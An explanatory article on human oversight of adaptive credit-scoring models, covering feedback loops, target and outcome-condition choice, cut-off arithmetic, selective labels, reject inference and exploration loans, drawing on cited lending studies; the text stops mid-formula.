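# Human oversight of algorithms that learn from their own results

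## How an adaptive system learns from its own results

An adaptive system is a decision system whose rule changes in response to the results of its own earlier decisions. Credit scoring is the main example. A lender uses a statistical model to choose among loan applicants, sees which borrowers repay, and refits the model on the repayment records. Software can update the rule automatically, or staff can update it on a schedule. A locked system applies the same rule until people replace it.

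Human oversight of an adaptive system is the control that people keep over it as it changes. In lending, people exercise some of this control over the model as a whole, when they choose what it should predict or approve a new version, and the rest over individual decisions, when a loan officer reconsiders an application. How lenders, supervisors and legislators should divide their effort between the two depends on how the system learns.

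In this setting, "learning" means only that software recalculates numerical weights so that the model's predictions fit the recorded outcomes more closely. The calculation does not test whether those outcomes were worth predicting.

### One lender's cycle

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications for personal loans each month. Each application includes features, which are the facts about the applicant that the model uses as inputs. According to the *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the US non-profit FinRegLab drew up with a working group of banks, developers most often build scores from payment history, the share of available credit in use, the length and mix of the credit history, and recent applications for credit.

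Before scoring anyone, the lender has to decide what the model will predict, which is called the target. Here the target is default. The lender also needs an outcome condition, a rule for when a loan counts as good or bad. This lender counts a loan as bad if the borrower falls 90 days overdue within 12 months of receiving the money. *PDx* (Amed, Chan and Banerjee, 2025), a proposal for keeping default models up to date at digital lenders, describes this condition as common. Default captures only part of the lender's objective, which is what it wants from the whole operation and how much weight it gives to profit, losses, access to credit and fairness. For instance, default doesn't measure how much interest a loan earned before it went bad.

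The model can now score the applications. It is a function f that turns an applicant's features x into a predicted probability of default, p = f(x). Whether the applicant would default, y, is unknown on the day of the decision, so the lender has to use the prediction instead (Baumann, 2025, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*). The lender then refuses applicants whose predicted risk is above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, an applicant at 7% gets a loan and an applicant at 13% does not. Many lenders convert p into a points score on which higher means safer, so the cut-off becomes a minimum. FICO and VantageScore, two of the most widely used scores in the United States, run from 300 to 850.

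At this cut-off the lender accepts 6,000 of the month's applicants and refuses 4,000. Over the next 12 months 5% of the accepted borrowers, 300 people, default, and the lender labels their loans bad and the other 5,700 good. The default rate is lower than the 10% cut-off because most accepted applicants are well below it. The lender has no labels for the refused applicants, a gap that statisticians call selective labels.

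| | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 4,000 | 48,000 |
| Accepted | 6,000 | 72,000 |
| of which good | 5,700 | 68,400 |
| of which bad | 300 | 3,600 |

Finally, the lender refits the model by adding the 6,000 new pairs of features and outcomes to its existing records and using software to compute a new f from the enlarged set. The lender then scores the next applicants with the new model, accepts a somewhat different group, and adds their repayments to the records a year later.

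*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes feedback in which a pair (x, y) enters the data for the next model only if the earlier decision was positive. A lender, for example, learns whether an applicant would repay only if it approves the loan, whereas a weather service that refits its models on new data can record rainfall whatever it forecast. Pagan and his co-authors add that a lending decision can also affect later data in other ways. It may change who applies next time, the borrower's credit score, or the chance of repayment, as when a lender charges a risky applicant more interest and so makes default more likely.

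The same loop runs in content ranking, where a platform shows users the items a model predicts they will click, records the clicks and refits the model on them. Fraud detection has a version of this loop. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which summarizes what 13 banks reported, says that models raise alerts, investigators follow them up, and some banks use their experts' feedback in model testing.

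### Recalibration, retraining and target revision

A lender that announces a model update may have changed the level of the predicted risks, the model's weights, or the target. People often confuse these changes, which call for different kinds of scrutiny.

Recalibration adjusts the level of predicted risk. FinRegLab notes that scores rank applicants by relative risk, while the actual likelihood of default changes with the economy. Suppose a recession raises defaults among comparable borrowers from 5% to 6%, but the ranking is still accurate. The lender can correct its predictions by multiplying every applicant's odds of default (the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment) by about 1.21, which turns a predicted 5% into 6%. This keeps applicants in the same order but can still change decisions. An applicant whose predicted risk rises from 9% to 10.7% now exceeds a 10%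 cut-off, unless the lender moves the cut-off too.

Retraining refits the model's weights on newer data without changing the target, and it can change how applicants rank. If people who have recently applied for several other loans start to repay better than they used to, a refit lowers the penalty for those applications, and these people move above others who had ranked ahead of them. The lender also has to choose which records to use. Amed and colleagues try a fixed starting date, from which the data set only grows, and a rolling window, which drops the oldest loans as new ones arrive. Developers may even switch to another type of model. In an experiment on Indian two-wheeler loans, XGBoost came to outperform the random forest that had performed best at first (both methods combine many decision trees). This was still retraining because the definition of a bad loan did not change.

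Target revision changes what the model predicts, the outcome condition, or the objective behind them. *PDx* uses different outcome conditions for two of its data sets. It counts American personal loans as bad if they are 90 days overdue within 12 months, and Indian loans as bad if they are 30 days overdue within 3 months. A borrower who misses the first instalment, catches up after 40 days and then pays everything on time has a good loan under the 12-month condition and a bad one under the 3-month condition. A lender that switched between them would have to relabel its old records, and its count of 300 bad loans a month would change even though no borrower had behaved differently. The lender could also replace default with profit, or give more weight to access. Repayment records cannot settle these choices, because somebody has to define success before the records can be evidence of success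 or failure.

Writers do not use these terms consistently. Amed and colleagues use "re-calibration" for refitting the whole model on an extended data set, which is retraining as defined above. A manager who hears the word and expects only a shift in level could approve a new ranking without proper review.

### Locked and adaptive systems in lending

*On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025), a study of sales forecasts, expresses how often a model is retrained as r, the number of new observations between refits. At r = 1, the forecaster refits the model after every observation, which amounts to continuous retraining. At the other extreme, the forecaster fits the model once and uses it for the whole period. Anything in between is periodic updating. For a lender that collects data monthly, r = 12 would mean one refit a year.

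Banks care most about whether the model can change while it is in use. In what FinRegLab calls online learning, software keeps updating the model's parameters as data arrive, while the bank is already using it to assess real applicants. In offline or batch learning, developers fit a model to a whole data set, and it stays the same until they launch a revised version. Banks develop their underwriting models offline. FinRegLab reports that continuously updating models are not widely used for bank credit decisions because of concerns that banks cannot manage the risks effectively. Part of the difficulty is that staff can validate a static model before it goes live and compare it with its predecessor, but a model that updates during use may have changed since they checked it.

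The European evidence is similar. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI’s impact on banking*, report that none of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops permits self-learning after deployment. The sample is small, the banks described their own practice, and the authors warn against generalising from it. FinRegLab's account likewise reflects the experience of large banks. Lenders outside banking could well differ, though Amed and his co-authors, in a general description of digital lending rather than a survey, say that models typically stay unchanged for nearly a year after they go into production.

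Periodic retraining appears to be the usual arrangement in lending today, and it blurs the line between locked and adaptive systems. Between retrainings, a bank's deployed model is fixed, so two applicants with identical features get the same score even if they apply a week apart. Over several versions the system adapts, because developers fit each version partly to the outcomes of loans that earlier versions helped to approve. A ban on self-learning after deployment stops the model from changing unattended but leaves this feedback loop in place.

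### Where people can act

People can intervene at four points in the loop: choosing the target, gathering data, approving an update and reviewing a case.

The first step is to choose the target, along with the outcome condition and the cut-off. At large banks, validators who are independent of the team that built the model also have a say in these choices. FinRegLab describes them examining, among other things, the outcome the model is designed to predict and how that outcome relates to the data. Many banks involve the validators before the model is finished, because objecting to a basic design choice at the end forces major rework.

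The lender decides separately what data to gather, including both the features it collects about applicants and the outcomes it later records. *AI-BAAM* (Ng, Chu and colleagues, 2025), a study of small-business lending in Malaysia, compared a model that used only application forms with one that also used bank statements. Adding bank statements raised the probability that the model would rank a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter from 0.647 to 0.806, where 0.5 is guesswork. The size of the gain is uncertain because only 37 of the 245 businesses in the validation set had defaulted, but refitting the model on the application forms alone could not have supplied the information in the bank statements.

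People can also approve updates to the model. Ng and colleagues describe a pipeline in which software retrains the model on a schedule, for example annually, or after an alert about drift. Drift is a change over time in the applicants or in the relation between their features and repayment. The model in use is called the champion and the retrained one a challenger. When a challenger consistently outperforms the champion, the software notifies designated bank officers, who review the results and promote it. The design also sends a small fraction of live applications through a new model before full release. *PDx* compares champion and challenger before each new production month, and people examine which features drive the predictions as well as accuracy. This wider review matters because an officer who sees only the accuracy figure that triggered the notice can add little to the software's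 comparison.

Finally, a person can intervene in an individual case. In FinRegLab's illustration, a lender might automatically approve applicants who score 700 or more, refuse those who score below 600, and analyze those in between further. If an employee does that analysis and departs from the model's recommendation, the decision is called an override.

Case-level oversight means reviewing or making individual decisions. System-level oversight means setting the target, deciding on the data, approving updates and monitoring results across many decisions. In the notation of Pagan and colleagues, a fully automated decision depends on the prediction alone, while a decision involving a person may also depend on z, outside information that the model lacks, such as a letter from a new employer. A loan officer who reads that letter can change one of the month's 10,000 decisions, whereas a committee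 that lowers the cut-off from 10% to 9% changes the result for every applicant between the two figures. The committee's change also affects which repayment records developers will have when they fit a later model.

Banks in the ECB's workshops reported that models mostly support human decisions on credit, except for small retail loans, which the summary describes as "sometimes" automated on one slide and "often" on another. The banks also meant different things by a "human in the loop". In some cases it meant only that an employee explained the decision to a customer who asked. This may help the customer, but it is case-level oversight only if the employee can also change the decision.

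## Who chooses what the system optimises

Before software can fit a model, someone has to turn a goal such as "lend to people who will pay us back" into a column of recorded values. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) call the chosen quantity the target variable and its categories, such as "good" and "bad" loans, class labels.

People roughly agree about which emails are spam but much less about who is a good employee, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*. A company could define good employees as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, traffic and public transport will make them late more often. The model will then rate them lower even if they do the job better than their colleagues, whether or not anyone at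 the company intended this.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, cite several reasons from Barocas and Selbst why the choice of target can disadvantage a group. The firm may pick a quality in which groups differ, when another target would have served it equally well with a smaller gap. The records may also measure the outcome less accurately for one group, as when arrests stand in for crime, or the available features may predict it less well. Inaccurate records are especially hard to detect because developers test a model on records held back from training, which may contain the same mistaken labels. In that case, a good test result shows only that the model reproduces the labels.

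### What counts as a bad loan

Staff at the lender in the worked example could change either number in its outcome condition, which is being 90 days overdue within 12 months. Suppose three people take out three-year loans. Ana falls 75 days behind in month 5, when a client pays her late, and then catches up for good. Ben is 100 days behind by month 7 but eventually repays everything, including late charges. Carla pays on time for 14 months and then stops.

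| | 90 days within 12 months | 60 days within 12 months | 120 days within 12 months | 90 days within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | good | bad | good | good |
| Ben | bad | bad | good | bad |
| Carla | good | good | good | bad |

Carla probably costs the lender more than the other two put together, yet she counts as good under every 12-month condition. Ben counts as bad under the lender's present condition, although with late charges his loan may have earned more than a punctual borrower's. The 90-day threshold also effectively shortens the 12-month window to about nine months, because a borrower who first misses a payment later than that cannot become 90 days overdue within the 12 months.

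There are practical reasons for choosing one condition over another. A lower threshold gives developers more bad loans to learn from, and a shorter window gives them the labels sooner. A 24-month window would catch Carla, but the newest loans with complete labels would then be two years old. Staff also have to define "overdue", for instance whether it includes a trivial unpaid fee or an agreed payment holiday. These considerations are sensible, but they concern the lender's convenience and costs, not which borrowers are truly bad.

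The choice matters most to people whose income is irregular. If the lender lowers the cutoff for default from 90 days late to 60, it relabels people like Ana, who run late and then pay, as defaulters. The next refit will rate applicants like her as riskier. The new model may well pass its tests, because the test loans carry the 60-day labels too.

### From predicted risk to a cut-off

Once the model has produced a probability of default p, the lender still has to decide how much risk to accept. Let r be what it earns on a loan that the borrower repays, after its own costs, and L what it loses on a loan that goes bad. With probability 1 − p the lender gains r, and with probability p it loses L. A lender that cares only about expected profit approves the loan if

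(1 − p)r > pL.

Adding pr to both sides gives r > p(r + L), so the lender should approve whenever p is below the cut-off

p* = r / (r + L).

Suppose the lender earns £120 on a £1,000 loan that is repaid and loses £880 on one that defaults. The cut-off is then a default risk of 120/1,000, or 12%. An applicant with a 15% risk brings an expected gain of £102 and an expected loss of £132, so the lender refuses the loan.

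Suppose a manager points out that customers who repay often come back, bringing later business worth £130 on average. Then r is £250 and the cut-off is 250/1,130, or about 22%. The applicant at 15% now brings an expected profit of about £80 and gets the loan, as does everyone else between 12% and 22%. The lender has changed only the value it places on a repaid loan, while the model and the data are the same as before.

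The formula also gives the ratio of loss to gain that any cut-off implies, L/r = (1 − p*)/p*. For the 10% cut-off in the earlier example, this ratio is nine. Managers who chose 10% out of habit have therefore accepted, perhaps without discussing it, that one default cancels the earnings on nine repaid loans.

A single cut-off makes sense only if r and L are about the same for everyone. An applicant with an 11% risk of default who will never borrow again is worth £10 to the lender, while one at 15% who will bring the £130 of later business is worth about £80. A model that predicts default still ranks the first applicant higher. Moving the cut-off can't change that ranking, so the lender would have to change the model's target from default to profit.

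### A lender that judged its staff on early default

In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) studied a British lender whose profit depended only partly on whether borrowers defaulted. It lent to people with poor credit records. The average first loan was about £290 for five and a half months, at an annual rate of more than 600%. Most of the profit came from customers who later topped up their loan or took out another. Repayment of the original amount explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

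Human examiners approved or refused first-time applicants but had no say over the loan amount or interest rate. The lender paid them a salary plus a bonus, which rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2018) explain in their working paper that the lender used this early measure because it thought it infeasible to wait one or two years to judge an examiner's performance. About 10% of examiners left every month.

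To test for bias, the researchers used an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If examiners hold everyone to the same standard, the applicants who only just get a loan should be equally profitable whichever group they belong to. If immigrants who only just get a loan are more profitable than native-born applicants who only just get one, examiners have been holding immigrants to a higher standard. Comparing the average borrower in each group would not reveal this, because most borrowers are not borderline cases.

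Each of the lender's branches assigned applicants to examiners by blind rotation (immigrants went only to examiners of the same background). This was close to random assignment, and some examiners were much stricter than others, so the researchers could estimate the profit on close calls, the applicants whom a lenient examiner would accept and a strict one would refuse. Their data covered 45,507 first-time applications and 254 examiners between 2012 and 2014.

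The table shows the estimated differences between these marginal applicants. The margins are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Difference in long-run profit | Difference in first-loan default |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant compared with native-born | +£570 (± £340) | −2.5 points (± 22) |
| Older compared with younger | +£348 (± £320) | −14.4 points (± 20) |
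| Women compared with men | −£10 (± £251) | −8.3 points (± 23) |

Marginal native-born applicants brought in £197 each, so marginal immigrants were almost four times as profitable. Marginal older applicants were about twice as profitable as younger ones. No difference in first-loan default is statistically significant, and Dobbie and colleagues conclude that examiners were unbiased on the measure that determined their pay. The estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion on their own, because they are compatible with marginal immigrants defaulting over 20 percentage points less often than native-born applicants, or nearly 20 points more often.

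Better evidence comes from the applicants whom stricter examiners refused. Dobbie and colleagues sorted examiners into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group's refusal rate was 8.5 percentage points higher than the most lenient group's, and its default rate was 2.3 points lower, but it made £29 less profit per applicant. An algorithm trained on long-run profit could have refused the same number of people and raised profit by £38 per applicant. The examiners were fairly good at avoiding early defaults, but they made less profit than they would have by refusing people at random.

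Their explanation needs no prejudice on the examiners' part. In a simplified version of their model, an examiner approves an applicant if

bβE ≥ t,

where E is the long-run profit the examiner expects, b is the strength of the bonus, β is how closely early results track long-run profit in the applicant's group, and t is the cost that the examiner attaches to approving a loan. The applicant therefore has to promise a profit of at least t/(bβ). If β is half as large for immigrants, because a missed week's wages is more likely to push them into an early default, then examiners will demand twice the profit from them. The data fit this account. At the same predicted risk of default, immigrants had a predicted profit £38 higher than native-born applicants, and older applicants £24 higher than younger ones.

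Both versions of the study end with a machine-learning rule that picks applicants by predicted long-run profit. In the working paper, the rule earned the lender 58% more per applicant at the margin and over 30% more across all applicants. The published article reports gains of 61% (£163) at the margin and 21% (£55) overall. The overall gain depends on a generous assumption. The researchers had no profit figures for people who never took a loan, so they assumed the algorithm predicted those profits perfectly. The estimated gain of £38 is more reliable because it uses only applicants who had received loans. It falls to £33 when the algorithm is not given nationality, age or gender.

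If this lender had replaced its examiners with an adaptive model trained on first-loan default, the model would probably have learned to make their mistake, and each refit would have made it better at predicting the wrong outcome. Profit may not have been the right target for the applicants either. "Bias" in this study means that the lender passed up profitable customers, who in this case were people who kept borrowing at around 600% a year. Dobbie and colleagues say that the effects of such credit on borrowers' welfare are largely unknown.

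### How organisations arrive at a target

The lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)* (2016) assign the task of defining the target to the data miner. Passi and Barocas describe a project in which many more people helped define it. One of them spent six months in 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. One of the company's subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to dealers. A project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

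At first, nobody could say what quality meant. Some staff thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. The business team defined it as whether a particular dealer was likely to finance the person, so the task became matching people to dealers. The data scientists then found that few dealers shared their approval decisions with CarCorp, so there was almost no data to train on.

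Business analysts proposed credit scores instead. Market research and word of mouth suggested that dealers were much more likely to finance people who scored above 500, so the target became whether a person's score exceeded 500. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, mostly as ranges such as 476 to 525, which straddled the threshold. In that range the models did little better than chance. The team considered buying more data but could not tell in advance whether it would help, and the project stopped.

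Over those months the target had changed from a dealer's willingness to lend to a score above 500. Most people looking for a car loan had some chance of reaching a dealer under the first target, but under the second, someone with a score of 490 might never have reached one, even though some dealers might have financed similar people before. Passi and Barocas don't think the earlier target was clearly better, since it would have repeated whatever prejudices the dealers already had. They report that the team did not explicitly debate the ethics of either version, and that the choice depended mostly on cost and the available data. Managers, analysts and data scientists all argued about the target, and dealers influenced it by not sharing their records, but Passi and Barocas describe no role for the people looking for a loan.

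Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, found similar improvisation when they interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. They asked each to recount a past project and then to choose a target for an invented one. The interviewees weighed five criteria:

- validity, or whether the target captures what the team actually cares about
- predictive performance
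- simplicity, which includes being able to explain the target to colleagues
- portability to other places and institutions
- resource requirements, meaning what it takes to build and maintain

The interviewees applied some of these criteria more firmly than others. They often accepted some loss of validity to keep a project simple or cheap, but several set fixed minimums for predictive performance. One would go ahead only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a ranking measure where random guessing scores 0.5. Another first tried to predict heart complications in people with diabetes, found this difficult, and switched to kidney complications, which were closely related to the biomarkers already in the data. The interviewee accepted this weakness because the aim was to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic.

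None of the 15 worked in lending, and the researchers recruited them through their own professional contacts, so the study can't show how common these habits are at banks. It does suggest looking at how teams weigh predictive performance, which they can read as a single number, against validity, which somebody has to argue for. If a lender's developers find that 60-day arrears are easier to predict than eventual loss, they have a ready reason to choose the 60-day target and no equally simple figure that counts against it.

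Guerdan and colleagues open with the example of predicting the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need for care. A classic 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues showed what can go wrong with that choice. It examined an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted costs, because costs were on record, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same risk score. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs would have found little wrong with it, and refitting it to the following year's bills would have preserved the error. To find the error, somebody had to compare the scores with a separate measure of illness.

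Lenders may also adopt a target that somebody else chose. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that organisations rarely make all the relevant decisions about the systems they use, since many important choices come before the purchase. The British lender bought a credit score from outside. According to Dobbie and colleagues, using that score to refuse the same additional share of applicants (8.5%) would have cut defaults by only 0.5 points, compared with the 2.3 points that examiners achieved. The researchers suspect that the score was calibrated for the whole credit market and did not suit people with poor credit records.

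Investors can change the profitable cut-off without changing the model. Dobbie and colleagues cite research by Keys and others, who found that American lenders had less reason to screen borrowers carefully when they could package subprime mortgages and sell them on. Selling a loan reduces the lender's L in the cut-off formula. If investors take on half of the £880 loss in the example, the profitable cut-off rises from 12% to about 21%, though the borrowers are as likely to default as before.

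In a bank, executives decide how much loss they will accept in return for growth, risk managers turn that decision into cut-offs, and validators can challenge the target before launch. Supervisors mostly examine the model afterwards, looking at what it is for and whether it suits that purpose. Applicants normally have no say. They can go to another lender if one will accept them, but they usually can't find out which outcome condition decided their case, let alone argue that a loan paid in full after running 75 days late should count as good.

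### Who should choose

The usual argument for leaving the choice to the lender is that it bears the losses. It also knows what a default costs and how often customers return, which an outsider would struggle to estimate. If a supervisor prescribed one target for every lender, any mistake in it would affect them all, and lenders could blame the supervisor when loans went bad. Dobbie and colleagues' results partly support this view. They estimate that the lender they studied could have removed the bias and earned more by properly pursuing its own long-run profit.

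However, the lender did not do so. Economists have often expected competition to make such errors costly, because a rival could profit from the good customers a biased lender turns away. Dobbie and colleagues compared branches in London, where competition was stronger, with branches in smaller cities and found similar bias against immigrants in both, though they treat the comparison as tentative. In their model, a rival that also judges its staff on early default will turn away the same people, which could explain the similarity.

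A more basic objection is that some costs never reach the lender. When a borrower defaults, the lender counts its own loss, but not the harm to the borrower's family, the bills that go unpaid elsewhere or the cost to public services. Call these outside costs c. A repaid loan may likewise bring the borrower benefits b beyond what the lender earns, such as a car that makes it possible to take a job. A decision that counted everyone's interests would use the cut-off

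(r + b) / (r + b + L + c).

With r at £120, L at £880 and outside costs of £400, the cut-off falls from 12% to about 9%. If a repaid loan also benefits the borrower by £200, the cut-off rises to 20%. These amounts are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure, but the example shows that taking account of other people does not always mean lending less. A supervisor who counted only the harm from default would refuse people for whom the loan was worth the risk.

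The lender has no commercial reason to estimate b or c, and neither will appear in its repayment records however often it refits the model. This is the strongest reason to give someone outside the firm a say in the choice. A supervisor need not write the target. The state could put a price on some of the outside costs, limit the interest and late charges that make certain bad outcomes profitable, or require lenders to count a loan as bad if the borrower could repay it only by borrowing again.

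Outside scrutiny can also help where a lender could cut a disparity at no cost. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) proposes that developers test several possible targets for bias before choosing one. For a lender, this would mean training models on, say, 60-day arrears, 90-day arrears and long-run profit, and comparing the earnings and the people refused under each. Passi and Barocas quote a warning from an earlier white paper on big data and civil rights that teams make many of these decisions early and quickly and seldom revisit them. A supervisor who sees only the finished model will not learn which alternatives the team dropped, or why. Requiring lenders to keep a record of the comparison would cost little next to building the models, and it would leave the decision with the people who know the business.

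The role applicants should have is less clear. They know what repayment records leave out, such as whether a missed instalment meant real trouble or a late wage, and whether a second loan was a convenience or needed because the first had not solved the problem. But their interests conflict. Existing borrowers might welcome a stricter target that lowered their interest rate, while people who have been refused would want a looser one, and a lender's consumer panel is more likely to include the borrowers. The case for consulting applicants also rests on argument so far, since the lending evidence here comes from comparing targets that firms and researchers chose. Applicants could contribute most usefully to the outcome condition, because they know from experience what happened after the ninetieth day.

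## Why a system's own outcome data can mislead it

A lender can choose its target and outcome condition carefully and still draw the wrong conclusions from its repayment records. The records leave out everyone the lender refused. They may also describe people whose finances or behaviour changed because of the lender's earlier decisions. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, people could react to the model even if the lender accepted everyone.

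### Mistakes that leave no record

Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose predicted default risk is above 10%, and 500 of the month's 10,000 applicants have moved house in the past year. If the model predicts a risk of 8% for these recent movers and the true risk is 14%, the lender approves them all, expects 40 defaults and gets 70. The next refit raises the estimate. If instead the model predicts 14% and the true risk is 8%, the lender refuses all 500 and never finds out that about 460 of them would have repaid. The refit has no new outcomes from recent movers that could lower the estimate, so the lender refuses the next 500 too.

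When labels are selective, retraining therefore tends to correct the error of accepting risky people but not the error of rejecting safe ones.

Real models do a little better than this because they also learn from similar people. If applicants who moved 13 months ago repay well, a refit may lower the predicted risk of those who moved 11 months ago. How much this helps depends partly on the type of model. A logistic regression extends the pattern it finds among accepted borrowers to people beyond the cut-off, whether or not the pattern holds for them. A model built from decision trees cannot extrapolate beyond the feature values in its training data.

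It also depends on why the lender refused people. If refusals depended only on recorded features, an accepted and a refused applicant with identical features would be equally likely to repay. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random". If staff also refused people for reasons missing from the data, such as a court judgment, the two applicants may differ in ways that refitting the model cannot detect.

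### How far retraining can go wrong

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a small example to prove that retraining on accepted cases can move a model as far as possible from the right answer. This happens even though every applicant in the example would repay and none of them changes their behaviour.

Each applicant has one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of people and +1 for the other 10%. The model has one parameter, θ, which can take any value from 0 to some maximum B. Its predicted probability of repayment is

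σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)),

and the lender approves anyone for whom θx is at least zero, which means a predicted repayment probability of at least 50%. To fit the model, software minimises the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened.

If the lender could see how all applicants would repay, the average loss would be

J(θ) = 0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

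The slope of this function is σ(θ) − 0.1. When θ is zero or more, σ(θ) is at least 0.5, so the slope is positive and the loss is lowest at θ = 0. That model predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone and approves them all.

If the lender starts with any θ above zero, it refuses everyone with x = −1, so its records contain only people with x = +1, all of whom repaid. The average loss on these records is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps falling as θ rises, so refitting sets θ to its maximum, B. The next round produces the same records and the same θ. With B set to 5, the two models compare as follows.

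| | Best model, θ = 0 | Refitted model, θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted repayment when x = +1 | 50% | 99.3% |
| Predicted repayment when x = −1 | 50% | 0.7% |
| Share of applicants approved | 100% | 10% |
| Average loss when x = +1 | 0.693 | 0.007 |
| Average loss on all applicants | 0.693 | 4.507 |

The refitted model gives nine-tenths of the applicants almost no chance of repaying, though all of them would. Yet it looks nearly perfect when tested on the lender's own records, which cover only people with x = +1.

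The example is artificial. The model has no constant term, so it cannot represent the fact that everyone repays. With a constant term, it could have learned this from the tenth of applicants it accepted. A lender that started at exactly θ = 0 would approve everyone and stay there. The proposition shows how large the error can be, but not its usual size. It also shows that retraining is not guaranteed to correct a model, however many rounds are run.

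### Tests that flatter the model

Bank officers usually see test results before deciding whether to replace the current lending model with a new one. If the test uses only accepted borrowers, it lacks the same information as the training data, which is whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

*Fighting sampling bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025) studied both problems, using simulations and a real lender's records. In the simulation, described in more detail in their preprint (2024), a lender scored 500 successive batches of applicants and refitted its model after each batch on everyone it had accepted so far. Tests on accepted borrowers suggested that about 1.4% of the applicants the model ranked as safest would turn out bad, but the figure was about 21% in a representative sample of applicants.

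The model improved as records accumulated, but it never performed as well as one trained on the outcomes of all applicants. The average gap in bad rates was about six percentage points. Most banks would probably see smaller gaps, since only 30% of the simulated applicants were good risks.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

Reject inference methods estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. The crudest method labels them all bad. Hard cut-off augmentation scores them with the existing model and labels each one good or bad according to a threshold. Parcelling sorts them into score bands and assumes a default rate for each band. If 10% of accepted borrowers in a band defaulted, an analyst might guess that 15% of the refused applicants in it would have, and label 15 out of every 100 bad at random. Reweighting gives more weight in training to accepted borrowers who resemble the wider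 pool of applicants, without adding any labels.

These methods are hard to judge, because a researcher usually doesn't know whether the refused applicants would have repaid either. Kozodoi and colleagues had unusual data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had accepted 1,967 applicants at random, without scoring them. Of these, 66% fell at least three consecutive months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants Monedo had accepted in the normal way. The researchers could train models on the ordinary records, with or without reject inference, and test them on the random sample.

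The table gives the bad rate among the applicants each model ranked as safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| How the model used refused applicants | Bad rate |
|---|---|
| Labelled them all bad | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off augmentation | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| Ignored them | 23.9% |
| Reweighting | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-labelling | 22.1% |

The last method, which the researchers developed themselves, first discards the refused applicants who least resemble accepted borrowers, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those who most resemble accepted borrowers, because they add little. A simple logistic regression then labels only the applicants with the highest and lowest predicted risks, marking more as bad risks than good. A stronger model trains on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until the results stop improving. The researchers leave many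 refused applicants unlabelled because they found that the errors from guessing every label did more harm than the remaining bias.

Five of the nine correction methods tested ranked below simply ignoring refused applicants. A manager who hears that a model "includes reject inference" should therefore ask which method the developers used and how they tested it.

For testing, Kozodoi and colleagues add refused applicants to the test set with random labels. They draw the labels many times and average the results. An applicant whose earlier score implied a 30% risk is labeled bad in about 30% of the draws. On the Monedo data, the typical error in the predicted bad rate was 3.6 percentage points when the test ignored refused applicants and 1.3 when it included them this way.

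Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training raised the expected return by up to 2.07 percentage points per dollar lent, and better evaluation by up to 5.76. Evaluation matters more here because the lender uses it to decide how many people to accept, and will accept too many if it trusts a test that overstates the model's performance.

These returns are simulated, not earned by a real lender. The 2024 preprint combined bad rates from the Monedo data with simulated loans, averaging $375 at 17.33% interest, and varied the share of a loan that the lender loses in a default. The quoted figures are the best cases. The gain from better evaluation was largest when the lender lost between 40% and 80% of a defaulted loan. When losses were very small or close to total, every evaluation method led the lender to the same acceptance rate, so the better one had no advantage.

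The training gains may also be smaller at a lender like the one in the worked example, which accepts 60% of applicants. In the simulations, self-labelling improved models only when the lender accepted fewer than 20%, though that limit depended on how risky the applicants were. The case for better testing is stronger, because the researchers' method predicted performance more accurately than a test that left out refused applicants, even when the scores for those applicants were badly distorted. Both methods require the lender to keep data on people it turned away, which raises privacy questions.

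### Buying the missing outcomes

Reject inference estimates whether refused applicants would have repaid, without observing any of them repay or default. Monedo learned that 66% of its applicants were bad risks only because it had lent to some of them at random. A lender can do the same on a smaller scale with exploration loans, which it grants to applicants its model rejects, to see whether they repay.

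Suppose the lender gives 80 loans to refused applicants with a predicted default risk of 25%. As before, a repaid loan earns £120 and a default costs £880. The expected result for each loan is

0.75 × £120 − 0.25 × £880 = −£130.

Across all 80, the lender expects 60 repaid loans to bring in £7,200 and 20 defaults to cost £17,600, a net loss of £10,400.

The loans may still be worth making. Imagine that 400 applicants a month fit this profile and that their true risk is 8%. Each loan would then earn £40 on average, so the 80 exploration loans would make £3,200, and lending to the whole group for a year would make another £192,000. The lender would also have little trouble telling the two cases apart, with about 6 defaults in one and 20 in the other. If q is the chance that the true risk is 8% rather than 25%, the trial pays when

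q × £195,200 > (1 − q) × £10,400,

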